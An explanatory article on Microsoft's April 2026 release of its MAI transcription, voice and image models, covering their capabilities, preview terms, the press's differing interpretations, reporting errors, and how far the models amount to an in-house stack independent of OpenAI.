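# Microsoft's April 2026 MAI models: the launch, the prices and the OpenAI partnership

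## What Microsoft released on 2 April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Microsoft put three of its own AI models on sale to software developers. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns recorded speech into text, MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, and MAI-Image-2 turns a written description into a picture. MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division that builds the models. In *Microsoft Releases AI Models for Transcription, Voice and Image Generation*, published by Dow Jones Newswires the same day, Cloonan (2026) reported that Microsoft was also working to deploy the models in its own consumer and commercial products.

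Accounts of the launch mention three Microsoft products. Microsoft Foundry is the service within Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, where developers rent AI models and build applications on them. It offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Microsoft's own. The MAI Playground is a website where people can try the MAI models and send comments to the teams that developed them. Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants for consumers and businesses, built into Windows, Office and other products.

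### Microsoft AI and the people who build its models

Before 2026 Microsoft built its AI products mainly on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and later also began working with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. As late as the spring of 2025, Bing and Copilot generated images almost entirely with OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology when it began selling its own models.

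The Microsoft AI division dates from March 2024, when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hired Mustafa Suleyman to run it. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and then the start-up Inflection AI. Much of Inflection's staff also moved to Microsoft. Suleyman's job initially focused on products. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) told employees that the company should now build "world-class AI products, like Copilot".

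Model building became more prominent in the second half of 2025. On 28 August the division announced MAI-Voice-1 and a text model, MAI-1-preview. Microsoft opened the text model to public testing and said it might power future versions of Copilot. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, that a company of Microsoft's size needed "the in-house expertise to create the strongest models in the world". In November Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence team, a group inside the division led by Suleyman. Superintelligence loosely means AI that equals or surpasses human ability across a wide range of fields, and Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing such systems by itself. Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, moved to the new team along with other senior researchers. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft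 launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman said the team's first frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, were "a good year or two" away.

Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people had built "the audio model", which GeekWire took to mean MAI-Transcribe-1, and that the image team had fewer than ten. A week earlier, GeekWire had reported that Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and other researchers from the institute were joining Suleyman at Microsoft.

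In mid-March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Microsoft was reorganising both Copilot and its superintelligence effort. Jacob Andreou took charge of the consumer and business versions of Copilot. He had joined Microsoft in 2025 after about eight years at Snap, the owner of Snapchat, and a period at the venture capital firm Greylock. He now reported to Nadella and, according to CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella*, kept a secondary, "dotted line" reporting relationship to Suleyman.

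That left Suleyman with the models. In the part of the memo that Neowin quoted, he said he would deliver "world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years". He gave two uses for them: improving Microsoft's products with versions tuned for business customers, and saving on COGS (cost of goods sold), which for an AI product is mostly the computing needed to run it. So before the April launch, Microsoft already had a reason to want cheap models besides income from developers. The change also meant that Suleyman, who was in charge of building MAI models, no longer ran the assistant, which was the most obvious place for Microsoft to use them.

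### What each model takes in and puts out

MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribes audio files in WAV, MP3 or FLAC format and detects the language automatically. VentureBeat reported a maximum file size of 200 megabytes at launch. A bidirectional audio encoder interprets each moment of sound using what comes before and after it, and a text decoder writes the transcript. This design suits finished recordings because the encoder needs the later sound. Microsoft trained the model on a mix of human-curated and machine-generated transcripts, according to Ken Yeung's newsletter *The AI Economy* (2026).

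MAI-Transcribe-1 covers 25 languages, which Microsoft chose because its own products are used most in them. Whisper, OpenAI's older transcription model, started with 99. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limits, gives the total as 25 but lists only 24. The missing language is evidently Norwegian. By June, the language table in Microsoft's developer documentation marked Norwegian as supported but left out Chinese, which the card includes, so it also came to 24.

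Three functions were still to come:

- real-time transcription, in which text appears while a person is talking;
- diarization, which separates the speakers in a recording;
- context biasing, which steers the model toward names and technical terms that the customer expects to hear.

Because the model lacked diarization, its transcripts of meetings and phone calls did not show who was speaking. Microsoft's launch material was inconsistent about real-time use. The model card puts real-time transcription out of scope, yet its table of suggested uses includes live captions for online events and call-centre transcription "in real time". Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) also recommends the model for real-time tasks such as captioning and dictation. The card's method for live captions more or less reconciles the two positions, since the developer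 cuts the incoming audio into short chunks and sends each one as a separate file. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026) reported that the model could process only files prepared in advance.

MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech. A developer sends plain text, or text in Speech Synthesis Markup Language, a tagging system that can mark a sentence for a certain emotion or tone, and gets back an audio file. At launch the model supported only English. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) lists support for a total of ten or more languages as coming "soon", and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1* page in the Foundry catalogue also lists speech with several speakers as coming "soon". In June Microsoft's documentation listed six ready-made voices for the model, all American, while Azure Speech, the wider service that hosts it, had more than 700 voices in its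 gallery.

Developers could also have the model imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Suleyman's launch post put the length at "just a few seconds", *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) put it at ten seconds, and the model card lists a maximum of 120 seconds. To use this feature, Foundry customers had to apply to Microsoft for access and then upload a recorded statement of consent from the person being imitated.

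MAI-Image-2 generates one image from a text prompt. It accepts only text, so a user cannot give it a photograph to alter. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture that fits the description. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the training period as January to March 2026 and the size only as a range, between 10 billion and 50 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training). The prompt can run to 32,000 tokens (the units in which providers count and bill text and image data).

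The card lists a maximum picture size of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Microsoft's online documentation in May gave developers a slightly looser rule, under which each side must measure at least 768 pixels and the total must not exceed 1,048,576 (1024 times 1024). The widest picture allowed is therefore 1,365 by 768 pixels, very nearly the 16:9 shape of a television screen. The same documentation listed limits on how often a customer could call the model, from nine requests a minute on the lowest tier to 90 on the highest.

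### One new model and two older ones

Posts by Suleyman and Moneypenny presented all three models as new. GeekWire more carefully distinguished one new model from two existing ones that Microsoft was making broadly available to developers for the first time.

| Model | First public appearance | Public access before 2 April 2026 | What changed on 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April 2026 | None | Launch in Foundry and the Playground |
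| MAI-Voice-1 | 28 August 2025 | Inside Copilot features | Sale to developers, with custom voices |
| MAI-Image-2 | 19 March 2026 | Playground, the start of a Copilot and Bing rollout, and selected customers | Sale to any Foundry developer |

For seven months before the April launch, people could hear the voice model but not build on it. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft’s New AI Models Add More Naturalistic Speech to Copilot*, listed Copilot Daily, Podcasts and Copilot Labs as the places to try it. The model is also older than the MAI Superintelligence team, so VentureBeat was wrong to describe the whole April launch as that team's first output. However, the version on sale was probably a revision, since the Foundry catalogue dates it 18 December 2025.

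Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* announced on 19 March that MAI-Image-2, the successor to MAI-Image-1, was available in the Playground. Only selected customers that needed large numbers of images, including the advertising group WPP, got API access at that point. The post said other developers would get the model in Foundry "soon", and they did two weeks later. GeekWire called the April launch Microsoft's first major model release since the reorganisation, which is true only if the Playground debut of MAI-Image-2, a few days after Nadella's memo, is not counted.

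TestingCatalog considered the wider access more significant than any of the models, because Microsoft had until then mostly limited its voice and image models to Copilot-style products. This is plainly right for those two models, since 2 April was the first day outside businesses could pay to put them in their own software.

The launch did not include MAI-1-preview, the text model from August 2025. None of the three April models can answer a question or write a document. Microsoft AI's post on MAI-Transcribe-1 suggested that developers could build a voice assistant by using it to transcribe the user's speech and MAI-Voice-1 to speak the reply, but they needed another model to write the reply.

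### The terms on which developers got them

All three models went on sale in public preview, a stage at which customers can use and pay for a service before Microsoft fully supports it. According to Microsoft's documentation as of June, the preview of the two speech models had no service-level agreement (a contractual promise about reliability) and was "not recommended for production workloads". In the launch post, Moneypenny had described the same two models as "designed for production use". Both statements can be true if the first is about the service and the second is about the models, but a business that read only the launch post would have misunderstood what Microsoft was prepared to guarantee.

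Customers in any country could call MAI-Transcribe-1, but they had to set up their Azure resource in East US or West US. MAI-Voice-1 was available in Central US, Japan West and Sweden Central, so an application that used both models on launch day needed resources in two regions. Microsoft promised more regions for both models.

The Playground was open only to users in the United States. The launch post, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026), no longer mentions this restriction and is marked "Updated as of June 9, 2026". A copy of the April text under the original headline, *Today we're announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Microsoft AI), has "US only" after the Playground's name. Both versions have the same prices and footnote on language rankings. The rest of the post can be checked against *Microsoft launches three new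 MAI AI models for Foundry* (Mitchell, 2026), a report of 7 April that follows the announcement closely. It makes the same claims about transcription speed, voice generation and price-performance as the June version, and also limits the Playground to the US.

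## How the press read the launch in April 2026

Reporters took most of the facts of the launch from Microsoft's announcement, so their stories largely agree on what the models did and what they cost, but they interpreted the launch differently. Some presented it as a challenge to OpenAI, some as a way to depend on OpenAI less, and some as a sign of how far Microsoft still had to go. Much of the disagreement comes from Suleyman's interviews with four outlets, because he emphasised different things in each.

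### Competing with OpenAI or depending on it less

VentureBeat took the launch as evidence that Microsoft intended "to compete directly with OpenAI, Google, and other frontier labs" in building models. Suleyman encouraged this view, telling the site that Microsoft was "now a top three lab just under OpenAI and Gemini" and would build leading models of every kind, including a large language model (the type behind ChatGPT). However, the only top-three ranking in Microsoft's launch post was for image generation. VentureBeat also pointed out that the three models handled only audio and images, and that Suleyman had not yet shown at Microsoft that he could deliver a leading language model.

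The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* went further, with a headline about "an AI empire without OpenAI". The article itself argued more carefully that Microsoft did not need to beat OpenAI on every benchmark, because developers at more than 80,000 companies already used Foundry and would choose the convenient option if Microsoft's models were good enough. This is plausible, but The Next Web gave no example of a customer that had switched, and it acknowledged that the partnership was not ending. Business Insider's *Microsoft released 3 new AI models* also emphasised competition, and its headline called OpenAI Microsoft's "close partner".

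VentureBeat and The Next Web both attributed the launch to the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI had renegotiated in the autumn of 2025, and VentureBeat wrote that the change had made the models possible. Fortune (2025) had reported in November that the old terms barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. But Microsoft released MAI-Voice-1 in August 2025, before the new terms, so the old ones evidently did not stop it from building speech models. The new contract matters much more for the large language model that Suleyman was promising.

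Other outlets claimed, more modestly, that Microsoft wanted to need OpenAI less. GeekWire wrote that the company was gaining "more control over its own destiny". TechCrunch described Microsoft as continuing, despite its ties to OpenAI, to push for a multimodal stack, a set of models that together handle text, speech and images. In Computerworld's *Microsoft builds its own AI stack* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said both companies were "quietly reducing reliance on each other while maintaining a working relationship".

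The best evidence for Gogia's description came from Yahoo Finance. In *Microsoft building its own high-powered AI models*, Howley (2026) reported that Microsoft had lost its right of first refusal as OpenAI's main cloud provider, that OpenAI had since signed deals with Oracle and Amazon, and that Microsoft had signed one with Anthropic. But Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI as of October 2025 and had just contributed to OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. That new investment makes it unlikely that Microsoft was building an empire without OpenAI.

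Neither GeekWire nor Computerworld estimated how much of Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models the new ones would replace, so it is hard to say how much the dependence had fallen. Relying less on OpenAI could also mean relying more on another company. Curry (2026) noted in eWeek's *Microsoft Plans to Build Advanced AI Models by 2027* that Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft launched in March to automate office tasks, used Anthropic's Claude. When Microsoft announced seven more in-house models in June, GeekWire described them as part of a plan to rely less on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

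### Mid-sized models and a shortage of computing power

Suleyman sounded much less confident in the Financial Times article *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*. He said Microsoft was "not able to build models in the very largest scale yet" and was "competing in the mid-class range". He called this range the best balance of cost, performance, quality and large-scale use, and said Microsoft would have the computing power for larger models later in 2026.

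The newspaper also explained why computing power was short. Microsoft has to divide its data centres between its own AI work, its traditional business software and cloud customers such as OpenAI. Local opposition and shortages of equipment, power and labour had slowed the building of new ones. When Microsoft rents more capacity to OpenAI, it may therefore have less for the team trying to build alternatives to OpenAI's models. Howley similarly wrote that the shortage had held back both OpenAI and Microsoft's own model building.

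VentureBeat gave the impression that Microsoft was close behind the leaders, while the Financial Times gave the impression that it was not yet trying to match them. Suleyman's two remarks can both be true if "top three" refers to image generation and "mid-class" refers to the size of the models. The "mid-class" remark is more useful for understanding the launch, because it explains why Microsoft had no leading text model to sell. It is less useful for judging MAI-Transcribe-1, since a model that only transcribes speech does not have to be as large as one that writes code and answers questions.

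Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) opened with Suleyman's plans and introduced the new transcription model only in its third paragraph. Suleyman said the objective was to reach the state of the art "certainly by 2027" in models that handle text, images and audio. Bloomberg reported Microsoft's claim that the transcription model beat rival products in 11 of 25 languages, a number that appears in a footnote to Suleyman's launch post. This was a more limited claim than the one in Nadella's post on X, reproduced by TestingCatalog, which called the model the "most accurate transcription model in world across 25 languages".

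Two outlets based stories on Bloomberg's interview and drew different conclusions. Howley thought the plan amounted to an admission that Microsoft wanted to wean itself off OpenAI's models. Curry thought it more or less confirmed that Microsoft's models were not yet as good as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. Curry's conclusion follows more directly from what Suleyman said, because a company that aims to reach the state of the art by 2027 has not reached it in April 2026, whereas Howley's depends on why Microsoft wants to reach it.

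Suleyman gave several dates in these interviews, and they refer to different things:

- Microsoft would have enough computing power to build the largest models later in 2026, he told the Financial Times.
- It would have state-of-the-art models by 2027, he told Bloomberg.
- It would reach "self-sufficiency", the ability to supply its own leading models, in two or three years, he told the Financial Times. To VentureBeat he described a roadmap of two to four years.

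So even if everything went to plan, Microsoft expected to need other companies' best models for at least another year, and probably longer.

### A plan to save money

The Verge focused on business in *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business* (Field, 2026). Asked about superintelligence, Suleyman said it was really about whether models could deliver "product value" for the millions of businesses that depend on Microsoft. He also said that MAI-Transcribe-1 was a "huge cost-saving" for Microsoft because it ran at half the GPU cost of other leading models. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

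The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus ridiculed this definition the same day in *The two wildest stories today in tech*, writing that by that standard mobile phones and Microsoft Word would be superintelligent too. He had a point, since in November Suleyman had defined "humanist superintelligence" in terms of "incredibly advanced AI capabilities", according to Fortune. But Suleyman had not simply replaced one definition with the other. He told VentureBeat at about the same time that the aim was to create something "truly in service of humanity" that people would continue to control. He seems to have used "superintelligence" for a distant goal in one interview and for his team's present work in the other.

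Microsoft's writing from before the launch supports the cost-saving reading better than most others, because Suleyman's March memo gave lower computing costs as a reason to build models. VentureBeat quoted another line from the memo, in which he promised the savings needed to run AI "at the immense scale required in the coming years". VentureBeat also linked the launch to pressure from investors, who wanted a return on Microsoft's spending on data centres. It reported, citing CNBC, that Microsoft's share price had fallen roughly 17% since January, while Howley put the fall at 23%.

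It is unclear how much Microsoft would save, because Suleyman did not say which competing models he had in mind or how his team had measured their costs. His wording also varied, from half the "GPUs" in VentureBeat to half the "GPU cost" in The Verge. These could differ, because the cost depends on which chips a company uses and what it pays for them.

### What analysts told customers

Gogia, the only outside analyst Computerworld quoted, said there was "very little here that is fundamentally new at the model level". In his view, speech recognition, speech generation and image generation are becoming commodities, because accuracy is improving everywhere, delays are shrinking and costs are converging. Once several models are good enough, he argued, customers can swap one for another. The company that runs the platform where they choose, test and deploy models then gains bargaining power over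 the companies that make them, which Gogia called "the real competitive move".

Gogia used the same argument to warn that leaving Foundry becomes "structurally difficult" once a company has built its data flows and its rules for using AI around the platform, even though buying everything there simplifies purchasing and oversight for companies that already use Microsoft's cloud. He added that trial projects often fail because a service is not available in the right region or language, and that the listed price leaves out the costs of testing and supervising AI systems.

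Gartner, the research and advisory firm, came to a similar conclusion four days after the launch. Its *First Take* (2026) described complete self-sufficiency as Microsoft's ultimate goal, with its own frontier models for businesses that prefer a single supplier. It also advised product leaders to diversify, because Microsoft's moves to integrate its models showed the risks of relying on one provider.

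If Gogia is right, a customer could follow Gartner's advice and still be locked in, because it could use OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's models through Foundry and depend on Microsoft for access to all of them. To reduce that risk, it would also need to be able to run its applications on another company's platform.

EMARKETER's *Microsoft’s new AI models signal its independence while challenging OpenAI and Google* was more enthusiastic. It told marketers to test Microsoft's transcription and image models "immediately" and predicted cheaper, faster AI infrastructure from Microsoft within 12 to 18 months. It also expected brands to reconsider their dependence on OpenAI or Google, but did not warn them about becoming dependent on Microsoft. Its accuracy and speed figures for the models came from Microsoft, and neither EMARKETER nor Gogia reported testing the models.

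### What the stories rested on

The outlets did not all start from the same evidence, but much of it came from Suleyman.

| Reading | Who gave it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is challenging OpenAI | VentureBeat, The Next Web, Business Insider | Suleyman's plans and the new OpenAI contract |
| Microsoft wants to depend on OpenAI less | GeekWire, Computerworld, Howley | Suleyman's plans, and deals that each company made with the other's rivals |
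| Microsoft's models are not yet at the frontier | Financial Times, Bloomberg, Curry | Suleyman's remarks on computing power and the 2027 target |
| Microsoft wants to make AI pay | Field | Suleyman's remarks on superintelligence and GPU costs |
| Customers should not rely on one supplier | Gartner | Microsoft's integration of its own models |

Suleyman's remarks spread well beyond the four outlets that interviewed him. Howley's story appeared two hours after Bloomberg's. GeekWire credited The Verge and VentureBeat for what it quoted, and EMARKETER credited VentureBeat. The Next Web gave no source for his remarks, which match ones he had made to VentureBeat and, the previous November, to Axios. OODA Loop's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* reproduced VentureBeat's opening paragraph. A claim that appeared in five places could easily have come from a single interview.

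Other reports relied on the launch post. Cloonan summarised it for Dow Jones Newswires and added that Copilot had not won over users as a clear alternative to ChatGPT. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Expands In-House AI Push with New MAI Models for Developers* presented the models as rivals to Google's on price and performance, but gave none of Google's prices. VentureBeat concluded that Microsoft had priced the models "below every major cloud competitor", but listed no competitor's prices. Both outlets repeated Microsoft's statement that MAI-Voice-1 could generate 60 seconds of speech in one second, and neither reported having timed the model itself.

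The press independently added mostly context. The Decoder's addition was probably the most useful. It noted that Cohere and Mistral, two smaller AI companies, had recently released open-source transcription models that performed at a similar level. That weakens the idea that Microsoft had pulled far ahead, although The Decoder did not present a test of its own. SiliconANGLE mentioned Maia 200, a Microsoft chip for running AI models that had come out in January. The chip is relevant to Microsoft's independence because a company that builds its own models still needs chips to run them.

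The interviews also produced facts that the launch post lacked, including details about the size of the teams. The ten people who built the audio model were the core of a larger operation. Suleyman told Field that a surrounding team managed suppliers and found data for the model builders, and the Financial Times put the whole superintelligence group at 350 people. VentureBeat, however, presented the ten as a challenge to the idea that advanced AI needs thousands of researchers.

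Suleyman told VentureBeat that he and Nadella had discussed "a clean lineage of models where the data is extremely clean", and VentureBeat suggested that properly licensed training data would lower the legal risk for business customers. But he told Field that the recordings behind MAI-Transcribe-1 included "vast amounts of data from the open web", along with studio recordings and contractors' recordings from noisy places. Data from the open web may be clean in the sense that it has been carefully filtered, but still be unlicensed, so customers worried about copyright would have needed to ask whether Microsoft had a licence.

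### Errors and corrections

Several outlets got important facts about the launch wrong. TechCrunch called MAI-Image-2 a video model, although it produces only still images. This error implied that Microsoft's models covered one more medium than they did.

ChannelNews' *Microsoft Takes Aim at Google, OpenAI with New AI Model* wrongly described the launch as Microsoft's first public release of proprietary models from outside the OpenAI partnership. Microsoft had released MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-1-preview at least seven months earlier, in August 2025, and Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Releases Its First AI Models* and Albergotti both covered them at the time. ChannelNews had not corrected the error as of June 2026.

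Smaller mistakes about dates also made things seem more recent than they were. SiliconANGLE presented all three models as new that day. The Next Web called MAI-Image-2 the oldest of the three, but MAI-Voice-1 is older by almost seven months. The Next Web also wrote that the superintelligence team would need "another year or two" to produce frontier models. Suleyman had told Axios "a good year or two" in November, so five months of that had passed by April.

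VentureBeat evidently corrected one error, the day of the launch. Its opening paragraph, as reproduced by OODA Loop, said Microsoft launched the models on a Wednesday, while VentureBeat's own page now correctly says Thursday. The same paragraph still wrongly claims that all three models were the superintelligence team's first output.

Some claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. Suleyman's remark about using half the GPUs was about the transcription model, but by the end of its article VentureBeat had applied it to all three models, and EMARKETER did the same. Suleyman also told VentureBeat that the partnership with OpenAI would last until at least 2032, and that Microsoft should be able to be independent if it ever needed to. EMARKETER, citing VentureBeat, reported that Microsoft planned to achieve complete independence from OpenAI by 2032.

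VentureBeat also reported that Microsoft's shares had just had their worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis. EMARKETER turned this into Microsoft's "worst quarter since 2008", and ChannelNews into its "weakest quarterly performance since 2008". Both phrases suggest that the business was doing badly. But according to Howley, Microsoft reported better earnings in late January than analysts expected, and its shares fell anyway because investors doubted that its spending on AI would pay off.

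## Whether the three models made a full in-house stack

VentureBeat wrote that Microsoft had built the April models "entirely in-house", and Computerworld's headline credited the company with its own AI stack. Both descriptions could refer to who trained the models, who owns them, or whether they learned without imitating a competitor's. Even if Microsoft fully owned all three models, they might not be enough to run an assistant such as Copilot.

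### What "in-house" can mean

In the strictest sense, an in-house model would meet five conditions:

- Microsoft's own staff trained it.
- Microsoft owns it and needs nobody's permission to sell or change it.
- It did not learn by copying another company's model.
- Microsoft had the right to use the data it learned from.
- It runs on chips that Microsoft designed.

Microsoft's staff almost certainly trained the April models. Microsoft AI describes MAI-Transcribe-1 in its model card as "built in-house by the Microsoft AI Superintelligence team", which fits Suleyman's account of the ten people behind it. He also told VentureBeat that his staff were "basically vibe coding" all day, describing what they wanted and letting AI tools write the code. He did not say whose tools they used, so another company's AI may have written some of the software used to build the models.

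The company that trains a model usually owns it, but not always. In June Microsoft announced that it would build a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that the clinic would own the model. Microsoft announced no such arrangement for the April models, which it sells under its own name. By contrast, Microsoft did not train OpenAI's models, but it hosts them and has a licence to use them.

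### Machine-made transcripts and distillation

The third condition concerns distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model. Distillation is a cheap way to gain abilities, but it requires an existing teacher. A company that relied on it would therefore still depend on other companies' progress, even if it owned every model it made.

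It is hard to judge whether MAI-Transcribe-1 was fully in-house. According to The AI Economy, Microsoft trained it partly on "machine-transcribed data", meaning recordings already transcribed by another speech system. Developers use such data because human transcription is slow and expensive, while software can process enormous amounts of audio. The new model learns to produce the same text from the same recordings.

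This counts as distillation from a competitor if MAI-Transcribe-1 learned in part from transcripts made by a competitor's model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, but not if one of Microsoft's older speech services made them. Microsoft's model card doesn't identify the system and has no section on training data. The new model's accuracy doesn't reveal which system it was either, because a student model can outperform its teacher if developers remove the teacher's bad transcripts and add good ones made by people.

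Microsoft's later statements make it less likely that it copied a competitor. Suleyman wrote in June that "we don't distill from other labs", in a post that covered the successor, MAI-Transcribe-1.5. In July, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* described a year-old plan to build models "without distillation from third-party models". All three April models fall within that year. However, neither post mentions the transcripts, and some developers might not count machine-made labels as "distillation".

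### Training data and chips

In the June post, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's datasets were "clean and appropriately licensed" and that it did not rely on unlicensed data. Microsoft's most detailed account of its data is for MAI-Thinking-1, a text model it launched the same day, and the wording there is looser. The model card, which The Stack quoted, describes a mixture of "publicly available and licensed" data written by people, including web pages, public code from GitHub, books and academic papers. Publicly available material is not necessarily licensed for training AI.

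*MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical blog post about the model's training data, describes some of the precautions. Microsoft's crawler, which collects web pages, obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. Microsoft also excluded sites on the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets", which covers sellers of pirated and counterfeit goods. These rules should keep out much of the most objectionable material, but they do not amount to a licence, because an owner who never wrote a robots.txt file has not agreed to let Microsoft use the site's content.

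Much less is known about the April models. Suleyman told VentureBeat that his team had been "buying up the data that we need", and he criticised open-source models for using data "in, let's say, inappropriate ways". Microsoft evidently paid for some of its data, but its rights to the open-web recordings used to train MAI-Transcribe-1 are unclear.

The April models probably do not meet the condition about chips. Suleyman measured the transcription model's efficiency in GPUs, a term people rarely use for Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip, so the model most likely ran on chips from Nvidia or another supplier. By June Microsoft was designing its models and Maia 200 to work together, which Suleyman said in a post had already made them 1.4 times as efficient. The same post announced that a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips was now operational. Microsoft also used Nvidia chips to train its largest model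 in the autumn, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Most people would still call a model in-house if it ran on another company's chips, but a company that has to buy its chips is not fully self-sufficient.

The April models were therefore in-house in the ordinary sense that Microsoft trained and owned them. The stricter claims about copying and licensed data came mostly in June and were about newer models. Microsoft published much less evidence for the April models.

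### What a full multimodal stack needs

"Stack" has two meanings in accounts of Microsoft's AI. It can mean everything from chips and data centres through models to finished products. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) used the word this way when it noted that Microsoft owned both the model and the cloud computing behind it. It can also mean the range of media a company's models can handle. A full multimodal stack would include Microsoft's own models for text, speech, images and video, and at least one model able to reason about what a user wants.

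Microsoft used the idea of a full stack more loosely in April. Microsoft AI titled its advice on building voice assistants "Voice Agents: The complete stack", but that stack included "your chosen LLM" (large language model), which the developer had to get elsewhere.

| Function | MAI models in April 2026 | What Microsoft added by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing recordings | MAI-Transcribe-1 | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and 2 |
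| Live transcription | None | A streaming version of MAI-Transcribe-2 |
| Turning text into speech | MAI-Voice-1, in English only | MAI-Voice-2 and 2.1, in more languages |
| Spoken conversation in a single model | None | MAI Realtime 1 |
| Generating images | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 |
| Editing images | None | MAI-Image-2.5 |
| Text and reasoning | Only MAI-1-preview, a test model from 2025 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
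| Writing software | No specialised model | MAI-Code-1-Flash and MAI Code 2 |
| Generating video | None | None |

The lack of a leading text and reasoning model mattered most, because an assistant must be able to interpret requests to be sellable, while video generation is optional.

### How a spoken request would pass through the models

Suppose someone says to Copilot, "Find me a free hour on Thursday and make a poster for my book club." The following steps are an illustration based on the voice-agent design Microsoft recommended to developers, and Copilot itself may divide the work differently.

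1. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns the recording into text. Because the model cannot transcribe a continuous stream, it has to wait until the person stops talking or until the software cuts off a chunk of sound.
2. A language model reads the text, recognises two separate requests and asks the calendar program for Thursday's appointments.
3. The language model chooses a free hour, writes a reply and writes a description of a suitable poster.
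4. MAI-Image-2 draws the poster from the description.
5. MAI-Voice-1 turns the reply into speech.

The April models could do three of these five steps, but the quality of the answer depends on the language model in the middle. In April, Microsoft mainly used OpenAI's models for that.

The other steps still matter. If MAI-Transcribe-1 transcribes "Thursday" as "Tuesday", even an excellent language model will search the wrong day. In its launch post, Microsoft AI likewise described accurate transcription as the basis on which a language model interprets what the user intends.

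If the user then asked for a darker background, there would be no image editor to change the poster. The language model could only rewrite the description and have MAI-Image-2 draw a new poster, which might differ in other ways too.

### Self-sufficiency and replacing OpenAI

Suleyman told VentureBeat that the mission was to make sure that "if Microsoft ever needs it", his team could supply leading models cheaply and be "completely independent". VentureBeat's subheading quoted "completely independent" without the condition, which made a contingency plan sound like a firm decision.

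Microsoft would be self-sufficient in Suleyman's sense if it could lose access to OpenAI's models and still run its products at an acceptable quality. Replacing OpenAI's models means using its own instead, which can happen one task at a time. Microsoft could use its own models for simple tasks because they are cheaper and still need OpenAI's for the hardest ones. It could also become self-sufficient and keep using OpenAI's models because customers prefer them.

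In-house models are valuable to Microsoft even if it seldom uses them, because they protect it if a supplier fails or raises its prices, and they strengthen its position in negotiations. But they are expensive to maintain. The best models improve quickly, and a backup that was competitive two years ago would be a poor substitute today, so Microsoft would have to keep training large models.

Microsoft only partly replaced OpenAI's models in MDASH, its system for finding security flaws in software. By late July, MDASH sent about 90% of its tasks to small, cheap models, which halved Microsoft's costs. It still relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the remaining 10%, which the smaller models could not handle.

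In an August interview with Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*, Ali Farhadi, who by then led Microsoft's superintelligence team, still described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

The main obstacle to Suleyman's 2027 target was still the shortage of computing power. He told VentureBeat that Microsoft first had to "set up the GPU clusters at the appropriate scale". A small team had made the transcription model, but that was weak evidence that Microsoft could soon make a leading language model, which takes thousands of chips and weeks of uninterrupted training.

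### The seven models of June

Microsoft filled several of the gaps two months later, on 2 June, when it announced what it called seven new models at its Build conference for developers. Windows Central pointed out that some were variants of the same underlying model. There were five kinds, for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and speech, and the image and speech models each also had a "Flash" version designed to be faster and cheaper. The Flash version of the speech model was still "coming soon".

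MAI-Thinking-1 was the most important addition because it was Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into specialised parts and activates a few at a time, which makes a large model cheaper to run. MAI-Thinking-1 can take in 256,000 tokens at once, enough for a 600-page document according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, and it can call other programs. In principle, it could therefore do the middle steps of the Copilot request.

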